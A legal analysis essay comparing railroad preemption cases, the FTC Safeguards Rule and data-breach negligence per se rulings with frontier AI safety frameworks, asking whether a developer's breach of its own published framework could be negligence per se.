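On January 18, 2002, a Canadian Pacific freight train derailed at Minot, North Dakota, and released a cloud of ammonia. When injured residents sued, the railroad relied on preemption, the principle that federal law displaces state law when the two conflict or when Congress intends it to. Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, a state may regulate a railroad safety matter until the federal government issues a rule covering it. The Supreme Court had held that such a rule could also displace common-law duties, including the duty of ordinary care.

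In *Mehl* (2006) and *Lundeen* (2007), federal judges went further and held that the Act barred suits even when a railroad had broken the federal rules. The judge in *Mehl* wrote that the Act had "absolved railroads from any common law liability" for breaking those rules. An injured person therefore could not rely on either the state's standard of care or the federal one.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, later wrote that these two decisions had moved Congress to act, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia quotes its account in *Harris v. Norfolk Southern Railway Corp*. The amendment's text also points to Minot, because it applies to pending suits over events on or after the date of the derailment. One opponent in the House, whose speech appears in Vote Smart's *Rail And Public Transportation Security Act Of 2007* (2007),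 called the events at Minot "horrible" but thought Congress could address them "without throwing out the Federal preemption."

Even after Congress amended the law, federal rules still displace a state's standard of care on the subjects they cover. For example, a plaintiff generally cannot argue that a train within the federal speed limit should have gone slower, but can sue if the train broke the limit. Representatives James Oberstar and Bennie Thompson told the Federal Railroad Administration that the amended law left all common-law claims intact, but the agency and the courts have read it more narrowly.

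The clause on a railroad's own plans works the same way. It saves "an action under State law" from preemption, and the statute expressly creates no federal right to sue. The clause does not make violating a plan negligence per se. State law still has to supply the claim and determine how much the violation proves.

### A collision at a hidden crossing

In June 2008, Robert Zimmerman was riding his motorcycle toward a railroad crossing in New Holland, Pennsylvania. A tavern beside the road hid much of the track, so a driver 76 feet from the crossing could see only 65 feet along the rails. Zimmerman noticed a train too late, braked hard and flew over his handlebars into the locomotive. The collision left him partially paralyzed.

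The federal appeals court for the region used his suit to explain the new law. Under the test that Judge Smith (2013) set out in *Zimmerman v. Norfolk S. Corp*, a claim survives if the plaintiff alleges that the railroad breached a federal standard of care or an internal rule it created under a federal regulation. Otherwise, the claim fails if a federal regulation covers the subject.

Temple Law Review's *Going Off the Rails* (2013) describes how the court ruled on Zimmerman's claims. His speeding claim survived because federal rules set a speed limit for each class of track. The limit is 10 miles per hour on the lowest class and 25 on the next. The train was going 24, and some records put this track in the lowest class. His claim about the upkeep of the crossing also survived. His negligence per se claim, which rested on a regulation about "adequate warning devices", failed. The court held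 that the regulation did not set a standard of care for the railroad, because the state was responsible for complying with it. The regulation still preempted the claim because it covered the subject.

The upkeep claim survived, which shows that the preemption test requires little precision. The court found a federal standard of care in a rule that requires certain crossing signs to be in good condition and visible to drivers. In *Gasques*, New York's highest court rejected very similar language about machinery as too general. The two courts were deciding different questions, so a railroad rule can be definite enough to save a claim from preemption and still leave the jury to decide what care the rule required.

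Zimmerman also relied on one of Norfolk Southern's own policies, which called for contacting landowners about obstructions outside the railroad's property. Judge Aldisert, dissenting in part in *Robert Zimmerman v. Norfolk Southern Corporation*, concluded that the company had not created this policy pursuant to a regulation. Zimmerman had cited three regulations, none of which required a policy on hidden crossings. One requires railroads to keep copies of their operating rules, another requires records of how they teach those rules to employees, and the third allows railroads to adopt stricter rules.

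Aldisert's conclusion on this point is not the court's holding. The majority let the claim about the obstructed view proceed under the railroad's ordinary duty to maintain a safe crossing, which federal law had not displaced. Zimmerman therefore did not need the policy to avoid preemption. The trial judge, Gardner (2011), had worried that Zimmerman's broader reading would discourage railroads from adopting internal policies, much as the ACLU had about police departments in *Peterson*.

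### Which company rules count

*Harris* also depended on the words "pursuant to". On July 21, 2009, Charles Harris was working in a coal-loading building in West Virginia when Norfolk Southern backed empty cars through it. A piece of rail broke away and several cars derailed. One hit a support, and the building collapsed with Harris inside. He argued that the railroad had to meet its own track standards, which were stricter than the federal ones.

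The federal track regulations set minimum requirements and allow railroads to adopt stricter ones. In *Harris*, the court held that a railroad creates a rule "pursuant to" a regulation only if the regulation requires it to have such a rule. The regulations allowed Norfolk Southern's own track standards but did not require them, so federal law preempted the claims based on those standards. Harris could still sue for breaches of the federal regulations themselves.

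Other regulations do require railroads to write rules. For example, each railroad "shall adopt and comply with an operating rule" that meets federal requirements for movements in which a locomotive pushes cars instead of pulling them. This resembles the framework statutes' requirement to "write, implement, comply with" a framework, but the rail regulation also specifies much of what the operating rule must contain. Harris alleged that both the company's rule and the federal one required the conductor to ride at the rear of the train.

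The court had more trouble with *Skrovig v. BNSF Railway* (2012), an earlier case from South Dakota. A driver had collided at a crossing with a ballast regulator, a machine that shapes the stone under railroad tracks. The plaintiff alleged that BNSF had broken its own rule on posting someone to warn traffic at crossings in hazardous conditions. A federal regulation required BNSF to write safety rules for such machines, but only to protect railroad workers. BNSF's rules were also meant to protect the communities it served.

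The South Dakota court let the plaintiff rely on BNSF's rules anyway. It reasoned that federal regulations contemplated stricter company rules, and held in the alternative that BNSF's rules fell under the clause on a railroad's own plans. According to *Harris*, the best explanation is that federal law required BNSF to write some rules on the subject, and the extra protection was part of those rules. On that reading, a company that must write a plan can be held to a promise in it that goes beyond the legal minimum.

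The FRA takes the opposite view of such promises. It reasons that a required plan resembles a federal standard of care because "Federal law requires it and determines its adequacy." But federal law does not determine whether precautions beyond the federal requirements are adequate. The agency also fears that liability for extra promises would discourage railroads from making them.

The FRA wrote this view into its passenger equipment rules. Under the section titled *Preemptive effect* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the federal standard of care includes any plan those rules require, but not the provisions of a plan "that exceed the requirements of this part." The agency's brake rules also have a section titled *Preemptive effect*, which repeats Congress's clause about a railroad's "own plan, rule, or standard" without that exclusion.

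The agency's policy is sensible, but the statute supports it less clearly. Congress referred to a failure to comply with the railroad's "own plan" and made no exception for the parts of a required plan that exceed the regulatory minimum. If a regulation requires a railroad to choose an inspection schedule, and it chooses weekly inspections when monthly ones would have been enough, the weekly schedule is still part of the required plan. If the extra inspections were treated as voluntary, the plaintiff could rely only on a monthly schedule, which the plan does not contain.

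Only half of the FRA's reason for treating a required plan as a standard of care applies to AI. The framework statutes clearly require a framework, so a plaintiff can distinguish a test promised in one from the track standards in *Harris*. But the statutes do not determine whether the promised test is adequate, which was the other half of the agency's reason.

The exclusion for stricter provisions is also hard to apply without a legal minimum. A developer could argue that every test in its framework exceeds the statute, because the statute requires no particular test. A plaintiff could answer that the statute requires compliance with the whole document, so none of it is voluntary once published. The plaintiff has the better reading of the duty to comply, but it does not follow that a developer's extra caution should define ordinary care for a jury.

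### What a broken plan proves

The rulings on company rules in *Zimmerman*, *Harris* and *Skrovig* concern which claims may proceed, not whether a jury that finds a railroad violated its plan must also find that it breached its duty of care. Congress preserved state-law claims without answering this question, so the result should depend on the state. A court that treats a violation of a regulation as negligence per se could treat a violation of the plan the same way, because a regulation ordered the railroad to follow the plan. A court following Ohio's rule on agency regulations would treat the violation as evidence of negligence at most.

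Plaintiffs can argue for a stronger effect. If a required plan is part of the "Federal standard of care", as the passenger equipment rule provides, a railroad that breaks the plan has failed to meet that standard. But courts in preemption cases apply the phrase to rules that require judgment, such as the rule on keeping crossing signs in good condition, and negligence per se would require a more definite provision. Section 20106(b) does not remove that requirement, so a railroad's promise to take "appropriate" precautions could save a claim from preemption and still leave the jury to decide what was reasonable.

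Internal rules can also matter without the clause. After an October 2015 storm washed out part of an embankment and flooded houses in Manchaca, Texas, homeowners accused Union Pacific of failing to provide proper drainage. They conceded they had no evidence that the company's internal drainage standards were based on a federal regulation, and cited its departures from them only to support a claim of ordinary negligence. The judge let most of the homeowners proceed because the federal drainage rule concerned the upkeep of existing drains and did not cover their claims. If it had, they would have faced the same obstacle as Harris.

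Railroad employees sue their employers under a different law, the Federal Employers' Liability Act (FELA). Under FELA, breaking a federal safety regulation is negligence per se, and if the violation contributed to the injury, the employee's own carelessness does not reduce the damages. These advantages apply to rules that the government prescribes, while a breach of the company's own operating rule is ordinarily only evidence of negligence.

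An employee may be able to avoid that limit when a regulation orders the railroad to "adopt and comply with" an operating rule, because breaking the company's rule then arguably violates the regulation too. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have to make the same argument, that breaking a privately written rule violates the law requiring the developer to follow it. The employee's argument is stronger because a federal agency has usually set much of the rule's content.

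FELA decisions also call for caution outside the railroad industry, because courts read the Act generously. *Kernan v. American Dredging Co.* (1958) applied FELA's principles to a seaman's death. A tug was towing a scow, a flat-bottomed boat, whose open-flame lamp was lower than a Coast Guard rule allowed, and the lamp ignited vapors on a river. The Supreme Court imposed liability even though the rule was meant to prevent collisions, not fires. Under the usual tort doctrine, the claim could have failed because the rule addressed a different type of harm, as the livestock owner's claim did in *Gorris*.

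Congress expressly preserved suits over a railroad's own plan because federal railroad law would otherwise have displaced them. California, New York and Illinois were legislating alongside their own tort law, so they did not need a similar clause to keep such suits available. AI developers might cite the lack of one in the framework statutes, but it proves little. If Congress overrode state AI laws, the wording of any such clause could determine whether a developer's violation of its own framework remained relevant in court.

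### Plans that an agency approves

Public officials review some railroad-written plans before the railroads rely on them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Passenger Train Emergency Preparedness* (2010) provides for the filing and approval of railroads' emergency plans. Another rule covers positive train control, technology that can automatically stop a train to prevent certain accidents. The Federal Railroad Administration (2010) describes how railroads submit their installation plans to the agency for review and approval.

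The most useful comparison for AI is the system safety program rule, 49 C.F.R. Part 270, which applies to passenger railroads. Each railroad must write a plan for finding hazards in its operations, assessing their risks and reducing them. Frontier AI developers do much the same for catastrophic risk under their frameworks, and the railroad rule similarly leaves many of the precautions to the company. But the FRA must approve the railroad's plan and can audit whether the railroad is following it.

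The two systems differ most in how a company changes its document and what an injured person can do with it:

| | Passenger railroad's system safety plan | Frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The FRA must approve the plan | No agency approves the text |
| Amendments | The railroad generally submits a change 60 days before it takes effect, for approval | The developer publishes and justifies a material change within 30 days of making it |
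| Audits | The railroad assesses itself every year, and the FRA conducts outside audits | Illinois alone requires independent audits |
| Use in damages suits | Federal law bars much of the program's material | The developer must publish the framework, with limited redactions |

FRA approval would answer part of the objection to a company writing its own standard, because someone outside the company has considered whether the plan meets the legal requirements. A railroad cannot put a weaker plan into effect on its own, whereas an AI developer can drop a test without asking anyone. Illinois's audits do not substitute for approval, because they test only compliance.

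The bar on evidence, by contrast, limits what injured people can use in court. A House bill summarized in Voteview's *110th Congress > House > Vote 973* directed the Secretary of Transportation to study whether courts should exclude reports and data from railroads' risk reduction programs in injury suits. The Secretary had to take into account public safety and the rights of injured people, and then issue a rule. Congress included a similar instruction in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008.

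Part 270 bars plaintiffs in suits for injury, death or property damage from obtaining or introducing information that a railroad compiled solely to plan, carry out or evaluate its system safety program. The protected material includes plans, hazard analyses and descriptions of measures chosen to reduce risks. Material the railroad compiled for another purpose remains available, even if the railroad also used it for the program.

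As a result, a plaintiff might have a claim that section 20106(b) saves from preemption but be unable to show the jury the plan it depends on. The plaintiff would have to rely on separate operating rules, inspection records or testimony about the accident. Congress preserved suits over violations of these plans in 2007, but the agency later made much of the evidence unavailable for one important kind of plan.

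Such a bar is usually meant to encourage candor, since a railroad may describe its hazards more honestly if the description cannot be used against it in court. The judges in *Zimmerman* disagreed about how far to apply this reasoning to a different protection, which keeps a railroad's accident report out of a suit for damages arising from a matter in the report. The majority excluded only the report on Zimmerman's own collision and allowed nine reports on other accidents. Judge Aldisert would have excluded them all to encourage candor.

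The framework statutes take a different approach by making the developer publish its text, so a plaintiff has much better access to it.

Agency approval would not make every clause suitable for negligence per se. An official can approve a plan that promises "appropriate safeguards" without deciding what those words require in a particular case. A court would still have to find a definite duty in the approved text, such as a requirement to inspect a named piece of equipment before each trip.

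## Company-written data security programs

Many financial companies also have to write their own safety document, and unlike passenger railroads they don't need an agency to approve it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies to set standards for protecting customers' information. The FTC issued the Safeguards Rule, 16 C.F.R. Part 314, in force since May 2003. Banks have their own regulators, so the FTC's rule covers other businesses that handle people's finances, such as mortgage lenders, credit bureaus and colleges that arrange student loans.

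The current text of the eCFR's *Standards for safeguarding customer information* requires a firm to "develop, implement, and maintain" a written information security program. Its safeguards must be "appropriate to" the firm's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the information it holds. The firm must also adjust the program as its business and risks change.

A company testing engineered rice could depart from its written procedures and still comply with the federal rules. The Safeguards Rule is closer to the framework statutes' duty to comply with a framework, because it requires a firm to implement its security program, and a firm that ignores the program has hardly done so. But the rule is stricter than that duty about quality. A firm can break the rule by faithfully following a program that doesn't suit its risks, while a developer can satisfy the duty by following a weak framework.

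### What the 2021 amendments made definite

The original rule did not require any particular technology. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Standards for safeguarding customer information* (2009), had the same "appropriate to" wording and left firms to identify their risks and choose safeguards to control them.

An early case shows how little this offered a plaintiff. In September 2004 a burglar stole a laptop from the home of John Wright, a financial analyst at the student loan company Brazos. Stacy Guin sued, alleging that Brazos had negligently let Wright keep unencrypted customer data on the laptop, according to EDUCAUSE's *Guin v. Brazos Higher Ed. Service Corp., Inc*. In 2006 a federal court in Minnesota ruled for Brazos without a trial. It found that the Act imposed no duty to encrypt the data, the law firm Duane Morris reported.

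The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) made the rule much more specific. The main changes took effect in June 2023, and a duty to report breaches followed in May 2024, according to Thompson Coburn's *Higher Education FAQ on GLBA* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR 314.4* (2025) now combines definite orders with choices that the firm makes for itself:

| Subject | What the firm must do | What depends on its judgment |
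|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Encrypt all customer information, both stored and in transit over external networks | It may use "effective alternative compensating controls" if it finds encryption infeasible and its Qualified Individual approves |
| Multi-factor authentication | Require it of anyone accessing any information system | The Qualified Individual may approve "reasonably equivalent" or more secure controls in writing |
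| Testing | Run yearly simulated attacks and check for known weaknesses every six months | It can skip both if it has "effective" continuous monitoring |
| Risk assessment | Put it in writing and repeat it periodically | It chooses the criteria for ranking its risks |

The Qualified Individual is the person a firm appoints to run its program. Multi-factor authentication requires two kinds of proof at login, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the yearly and six-monthly tests and don't have to put their risk assessment in writing.

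If a burglar took Wright's laptop today, a jury could first ask whether Brazos had encrypted the data and, if not, whether the Qualified Individual had approved a substitute. If neither had happened, Brazos would have broken the rule, and no one would need to decide how a reasonable lender protects a laptop. But if the Qualified Individual had approved a substitute, the jury would have to decide whether encryption was really infeasible and whether the substitute was effective.

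An exception that depends on the firm's own official therefore doesn't make the whole rule vague, and it causes problems only when the official has used it. The authentication clause is easier to apply than the encryption clause because it requires written approval, so a firm can't easily claim after a breach that someone had agreed to an exception. A frontier AI framework could likewise require a promised test unless a named official approves a substitute in writing before release.

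Other parts of the Safeguards Rule remain as general as before. The firm still designs its program around its own risk assessment, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *GLBA Reference Guide* (2023) describes for colleges. A jury could tell whether a firm had written an assessment, but to judge whether the assessment was good enough, it would have to decide what a careful firm would have found.

### A statement of policy in Georgia

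The Act behind the rule is far less useful to an injured person. Stephen Jenkins sued a bank for negligence, alleging that a teller had looked up his confidential information and given it to her husband, who used it to steal Jenkins's identity. Jenkins relied on section 6801(a) of the Act, which declares it "the policy of the Congress" that financial institutions have a continuing obligation to protect their customers' information.

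Georgia's Court of Appeals let the claim proceed. A state statute allows damages for breach of a legal duty even if the law that creates the duty gives no right to sue, and the court thought section 6801(a) created such a duty. The Georgia Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Hines (2013), in *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A., et al. v. Jenkins*, called the section an "aspirational statement of Congressional policy" with no "ascertainable standard of conduct". He took the next subsection, which requires agencies to write the standards, as confirmation that Congress had not written any in section 6801(a).

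Hines noted that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, but he did not reject the claim for that reason. The problem was that section 6801(a), as he read it, did not require anyone to do anything. Even the vague clause in *Heath* on buildings "dangerous to life" prohibited something. California's legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" looks like the same kind of statement as section 6801(a). A plaintiff would do better to rely on SB 53's requirement to comply with a framework.

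Jenkins also cited the Safeguards Rule. Hines declined to consider it because the Court of Appeals had not relied on it, and noted that it covers only firms under the FTC's jurisdiction. He therefore left open whether violating a regulation issued under the Act could support a negligence claim.

### The Equifax rulings

A federal judge in Georgia answered that question in lawsuits against Equifax, a credit bureau. Between May and July 2017, hackers used a flaw in software at the company to steal information about nearly 148 million Americans. Consumers and banks sued separately, and Chief Judge Thomas Thrash ruled on both groups' claims on January 28, 2019.

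The banks relied on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the Safeguards Rule and section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Thrash held that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act alone was too general to support negligence per se but that the Safeguards Rule set an ascertainable standard, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Northern District of Georgia Rules in Equifax Data Breach Cases* (2019). He let the claim based on the rule proceed for banks that had reissued payment cards or refunded customers.

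That was generous to the banks, because the rule did not yet require encryption or multi-factor authentication. It mainly required appropriate safeguards, and New York's highest court has rejected similar wording in construction rules as a basis for a claim. A better defence of the ruling is that even the old rule required some specific acts, such as assigning someone to coordinate the program. But breaching one of those duties would support a claim only if the breach had helped cause the theft.

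The consumers' claim was harder to justify. They alleged that Equifax had violated section 5 by "failing to use reasonable measures" to protect their information. Equifax objected that section 5 imposes no specific duty. In the consumer ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2019) reasoned that inadequate data security can violate section 5, that consumers belong to the class it protects, and that they had suffered the type of harm it is meant to prevent. The court did not explain how a jury could find a violation without first deciding what security was reasonable, the question the specificity requirement is supposed to remove.

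He also cited two decisions as suggesting that the FTC Act can support negligence per se under Georgia law. Both concerned franchise sales, where a detailed FTC rule lists what a seller must disclose, so they offer little support for a claim based on the word "unfair" alone.

Equifax also relied on *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a 2018 decision in which the federal appeals court that covers Georgia set aside an FTC order on data security because the order was too vague to enforce. Thrash replied, correctly, that the appeals court had not put data security beyond the reach of section 5. But the decision also raises a circularity problem. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2019), an advocacy group, points out, the FTC had argued that it needed to prove only a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The appeals court also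 required a well-established legal standard of unfairness, and presumed that this standard was the common law of negligence. If so, a jury asked whether Equifax's security was unfair would be deciding whether Equifax was negligent.

Both rulings came before any evidence was presented, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. They allowed the claims to continue but did not find that Equifax had broken either law.

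### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Courts have since disagreed about section 5, often for reasons unrelated to vagueness. The largest recent case concerns Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. In February 2024 the criminal group ALPHV broke into its network and allegedly took Social Security numbers, medical records and payment details. Patients alleged that the company and its owners had failed to require multi-factor authentication, monitor the network or separate sensitive information from other data. Their negligence per se claim relied on section 5 and on HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law.

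Neither law lets individuals sue. Two federal courts applying Minnesota law had dismissed similar claims for that reason, in *Netgain* (2022) and *Quaife* (2024), while others had let negligence per se claims continue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) considered the law on this question too unclear to justify dismissal. It applied a test with only two conditions, that the plaintiffs belong to the protected class and that their harm is the type the law was meant to prevent, and found both met. The judge did not consider whether section 5 was definite enough, so the ruling offers little help to a plaintiff who faces that objection.

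The patients' most specific allegation, the lack of multi-factor authentication, was part of their ordinary negligence claim, which also survived. HIPAA and section 5 added a broader legal duty, but no question as simple for a jury to decide.

A federal court in Missouri had reached the opposite result on section 5 three months earlier, in *Negron v. Ascension Health*. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the Missouri court dismissed the section 5 claim because the FTC does not "legislate a standard of care for data security". The Missouri court kept the claim based on HIPAA, which has its own security regulations. *Negron* is the clearest recent ruling that section 5 is too indefinite.

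Two decisions from 2026 rest on other grounds. In one, Judge Lee Rosenthal dismissed claims against New Era Enterprises under section 5 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, reasoning that Texas does not recognise negligence per se, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Era Enterprises Convinces Court to Narrow Data Breach Suit* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with *Perry*, where the Texas Supreme Court spent most of its opinion deciding whether to apply the doctrine. The judge may have meant that Texas treats negligence per se as a way of proving negligence, not as a separate claim. If so, the ruling concerns how lawyers should label their arguments and has little bearing on which laws are suitable for the doctrine.

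The last decision, the North Carolina Superior Court's *Dougherty v. Bojangles Rests., Inc.* (2026), concerned a data breach at a restaurant chain. Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had already abandoned negligence per se, but the court added that neither the FTC Act nor the HIPAA regulations are "public safety laws". North Carolina applies the doctrine to its electrical code, so the objection concerns the law's subject rather than its precision. A plaintiff relying on a frontier AI act would have a good answer, because these acts define catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

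These are the main rulings, with their grounds:

| Case | Law relied on | Could the claim proceed? | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jenkins* (Georgia, 2013) | Policy statement in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | No | No standard of conduct |
| *Equifax*, banks (2019) | Safeguards Rule | Yes | The rule sets an ascertainable standard |
| *Equifax*, consumers (2019) | Section 5 | Yes | Class and harm fit; poor security can be unfair |
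| *Netgain* (2022) | Federal data security law | No | No private right of action |
| *Negron* (2025) | Section 5 | No | The FTC sets no standard of care |
| *Change Healthcare* (2025) | Section 5 and HIPAA | Yes | Class and harm fit; effect of no private right unclear |
| *New Era* (2026) | Section 5 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | No | Texas law on negligence per se |
| *Bojangles* (2026) | Section 5 and HIPAA | No; abandoned | Not public safety laws |

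The lack of a private right of action is in principle a weak objection to negligence per se, because a plaintiff who could sue under the statute would have less need of the doctrine. The objection is stronger where the legislature expressly denied a private right, as New York and Illinois did in their framework statutes. A judge inclined to follow *Netgain* would have firmer grounds under those acts than under a federal law that doesn't mention one.

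Ordinary negligence claims have been more dependable. The North Carolina court let one continue against Bojangles. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that a federal court in Utah did the same in October 2025 in a case against Academy Mortgage, whose customers' data hackers had published on the dark web.

### Whether enforcement can make a general duty definite

Courts that accept section 5 could defend their position by pointing to the FTC's enforcement record. The agency has brought data security cases for more than twenty years, and its complaints describe specific failures. In its case against Equifax, for example, it alleged that the company had not confirmed that employees installed a security patch. Equifax had also kept administrators' passwords in unprotected text files and let security certificates stay out of date for ten months, according to Ifrah Law's *Equifax Settlement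 Teaches the Dos and Don’ts About Data Security*.

On this view, "unfair" gradually acquires a definite meaning, much as "reasonable" does when courts decide enough similar cases. A company that reads the FTC's complaints knows not to keep passwords in an open file. A judge could adopt that precaution as the standard and ask the jury only whether the company had followed it. Deference would also make more sense, because the agency Congress put in charge of unfair practices would have considered the specific precaution.

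The main objection is that a complaint is only an accusation, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Companies often settle without admitting fault, and their competitors have no chance to argue that the FTC asked for too much. Some of the record also comes too late. In 2017, Equifax could not have looked to its own later settlement to learn what the law required, although it might have learned this from earlier cases against other companies.

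Even a long list of failures may not give a court a rule to apply. The FTC alleged several faults at Equifax together and did not have to prove that any one of them alone was unfair. A judge would have to choose which faults were enough, and the jury would apply the judge's standard rather than the legislature's, as Alaska's courts feared. *LabMD* shows that an order can also be as vague as the statute it enforces.

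The enforcement record therefore works better as evidence of what a company should have known than as a source of binding rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited past FTC actions for a more limited purpose, to show that section 5 is partly meant to protect people from data breaches. The 2021 amendments are a better way to make a duty precise, because the FTC proposed them publicly, took comments and made encryption and multi-factor authentication the default for every firm the rule covers.

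State enforcement of the framework statutes would probably be even less useful to outsiders. Section 5 has the same wording for every company, but each AI developer writes its own framework. If California's attorney general and OpenAI settled a dispute over what "sufficiently minimize" means, Anthropic could argue that it had promised something else. The settlement would matter more in a later suit against OpenAI, because OpenAI was a party to it.

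### The firm's own program in court

The FTC has come closer than any court to holding a financial firm to its own written policy. To meet its obligations under the Safeguards Rule, Ascension Data & Analytics, a Texas company that serves mortgage businesses, wrote a policy on managing contractor risks. The FTC alleged that Ascension did not make sure contractors followed the policy, and that one of them exposed sensitive information through insecure cloud storage. The company settled, so no judge decided whether departing from the policy was itself a violation.

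No court appears to have gone further and used a firm's written program as the standard for negligence per se. None of *Guin*, *Jenkins*, the *Equifax* rulings or the recent decisions from Minnesota, Missouri, Utah, Texas and North Carolina seems to do so. Most data-breach suits settle, and some rulings are hard to find, so there may be an exception.

In *Guin* the written program helped the defendant. *Cyber Security of Consumers’ Financial Information*, by the law firm Cole, Scott & Kissane, cites the case in advising that a company accused of violating the Act can seek judgment before trial by showing that it had written security policies. That advice has been less reliable since 2021, because a policy does not excuse a firm that left its data unencrypted without an approved substitute. A written framework would also be a poor defence under the framework statutes, since having one does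 not excuse a developer for breaking it.

Plaintiffs have also had difficulty enforcing companies' security promises as contracts. Some of Equifax's customers based a contract claim on its privacy policy, which promised to limit access to personal information to people who needed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia accepted that a privacy policy can be a contract, but these customers had not alleged that they read or relied on the policy, and Equifax's terms excluded damages. Someone injured by an AI model is even less likely to have read the developer's framework or to have any contract with the developer.

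The Change Healthcare patients brought a different kind of contract claim. HIPAA requires companies that handle medical data for others to sign agreements promising to protect it, and the patients sued as intended beneficiaries of those agreements. The court agreed that patients are intended beneficiaries but dismissed the claim because the only breaches they alleged were HIPAA violations. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, and they could not avoid that limit by suing over a contract that merely repeated HIPAA's requirements.

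A claim based on an AI framework might avoid this problem. The promised test would appear in the framework but not in the statute, so the plaintiff would not be suing over a copy of the legislature's rule. The developer could again object, however, that no legislature had considered the test.

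## What the cases share, and how they apply to a framework breach

No court appears to have decided whether breaking a frontier AI framework is negligence per se. The nearest guide is how courts and legislatures have treated other safety texts:

| Text | Who wrote it | Who adopted or approved it | Could the party it bound change it alone? | How definite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps on vehicles, *Martin* (New York, 1920) | Legislature | Legislature | No | Definite | Negligence per se |
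| Fire door, *Alderman's* (Minnesota, 1995) | Private code body | State fire marshal | No | Definite | Negligence per se |
| Air-tank drain, *Harned* (Alaska, 1983) | Engineers' society | State of Alaska | No | Definite | Negligence per se |
| Electrical codes, *Hillman* (Oregon, 1958) | Mostly private committees | No one, validly | No | Not decided | Codes void, and no use as evidence |
| "Dangerous to life" clause, *Heath* (New Mexico, 2008) | Building officials' association | City | No | Vague | Ordinary negligence only |
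| Concrete forms, *Morris* (New York, 2007) | Labor commissioner | Labor commissioner | No | Partly definite | Claim allowed on the definite part, as evidence of negligence |
| Crop containment, rice cases (2009–2011) | Federal agency | Federal agency | No | Definite result, no method | Ordinary negligence only |
| Safeguards Rule, *Equifax* (2019) | FTC | FTC | No | Mostly general at the time | Claim could proceed |
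| Spill manual, *Wright* (Indiana, 2002) | The store | No one | Yes | Not decided | Not the standard of care |
| Police manual, *Peterson* (California, 1979) | City officials | The same officials | The city could, the officer could not | Partly a matter of judgment | Presumption of negligence, until the legislature overruled it |
| A railroad's required plan, § 20106(b) | The railroad | A federal agency, for some plans | Not if the agency must approve changes | Varies | Suit survives preemption, and state law decides the effect |
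| Frontier AI framework | The developer | No one | Yes | Varies by clause | Undecided |

### What the outcomes depend on

In the three cases that ended in negligence per se, a public body had given the text the force of law, the defendant could not change it, and the rule was definite. Because all three features were present each time, these cases alone can't show which one mattered. Closer comparisons help answer that for two of the features.

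Definiteness matters regardless of who wrote or adopted the rule. In *Heath*, the four-inch railing rule and the "dangerous to life" clause came from the same code, and the court considered only the first definite. In *Morris*, the court found one part of a single sentence definite and the other part not. Each comparison involves the same author and the same adopting body, so neither can explain the difference.

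Public adoption also matters by itself. In *Harned*, the missing drain might have been only evidence of negligence under South Dakota law, because South Dakota had not yet adopted the engineers' code. Similarly, in *Hillman*, the National Electrical Code lacked the legal effect it has had in Alaska and North Carolina because Oregon's adoption of it was faulty.

No case isolates the effect of the defendant's power to change the text. Wal-Mart could rewrite its manual at will, but no law required it to follow the manual. Long Beach could rewrite its police manual, but the legislature's later reversal of *Peterson* was part of a political bargain. In *Hillman*, outsiders held the power to change the text. So a developer can't cite a case under which that power alone would let it win, and a plaintiff can't cite one in which a court applied negligence per se despite it. Required railroad plans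 are the closest match to a framework, but Congress let the states decide how those plans bear on breach.

Private authorship is no bar to negligence per se, but the authors in *Harned* and *Alderman's* were not the defendants.

The carpenter in *Morris* relied on an agency rule in New York, so a definite clause helped him less than it might have helped a plaintiff in Alaska. *Equifax* was decided before any evidence was presented, so it deserves less weight than a ruling after a trial.

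### A promised test and an early release

Suppose that Northgate, an invented developer large enough for SB 53 to require a framework, has published one with these two clauses:

- **Clause A:** An outside team will finish a biological-misuse test of each new model before release.
- **Clause B:** Mitigations will be adequate.

The test measures how much a model would help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Events then run as follows:

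| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Northgate releases a model without the test |
| March 5 | It revises its framework and drops clause A |
| March 10 | Someone misuses the model and injures the plaintiff |
| April 4 | Northgate publishes the revision, on the last day the law allows |

This analysis assumes that the missing test caused the injury, that SB 53 protects people like the plaintiff, and that the injury is the type of harm the statute is meant to prevent. The first assumption is generous to the plaintiff, because Clause A requires Northgate to finish the test but not to act on the result. A real plaintiff would have to prove that a bad result would have changed the release.

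Clause A is definite, because the jury has to decide only whether an outside team had finished the test by March 1. The clause also meets the stricter New York test in *Mann*, because it identifies a hazard and requires a specific action to address it. Unlike the rice rules, it doesn't make Northgate answer for events beyond its control. Northgate can't control how fast the outside team works, but it can delay the release until the team finishes.

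A judge might still have to interpret "outside" or "release", but that would not help Northgate here, since nobody ran a test.

Clause B is not definite because "adequate" only restates ordinary care. In New Mexico, a linked passage could make it definite, for example by defining mitigations as adequate only when a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests in a fixed set.

Even the state might struggle to enforce clause B. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that SB 53 sets fines for violating a company's own framework but that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

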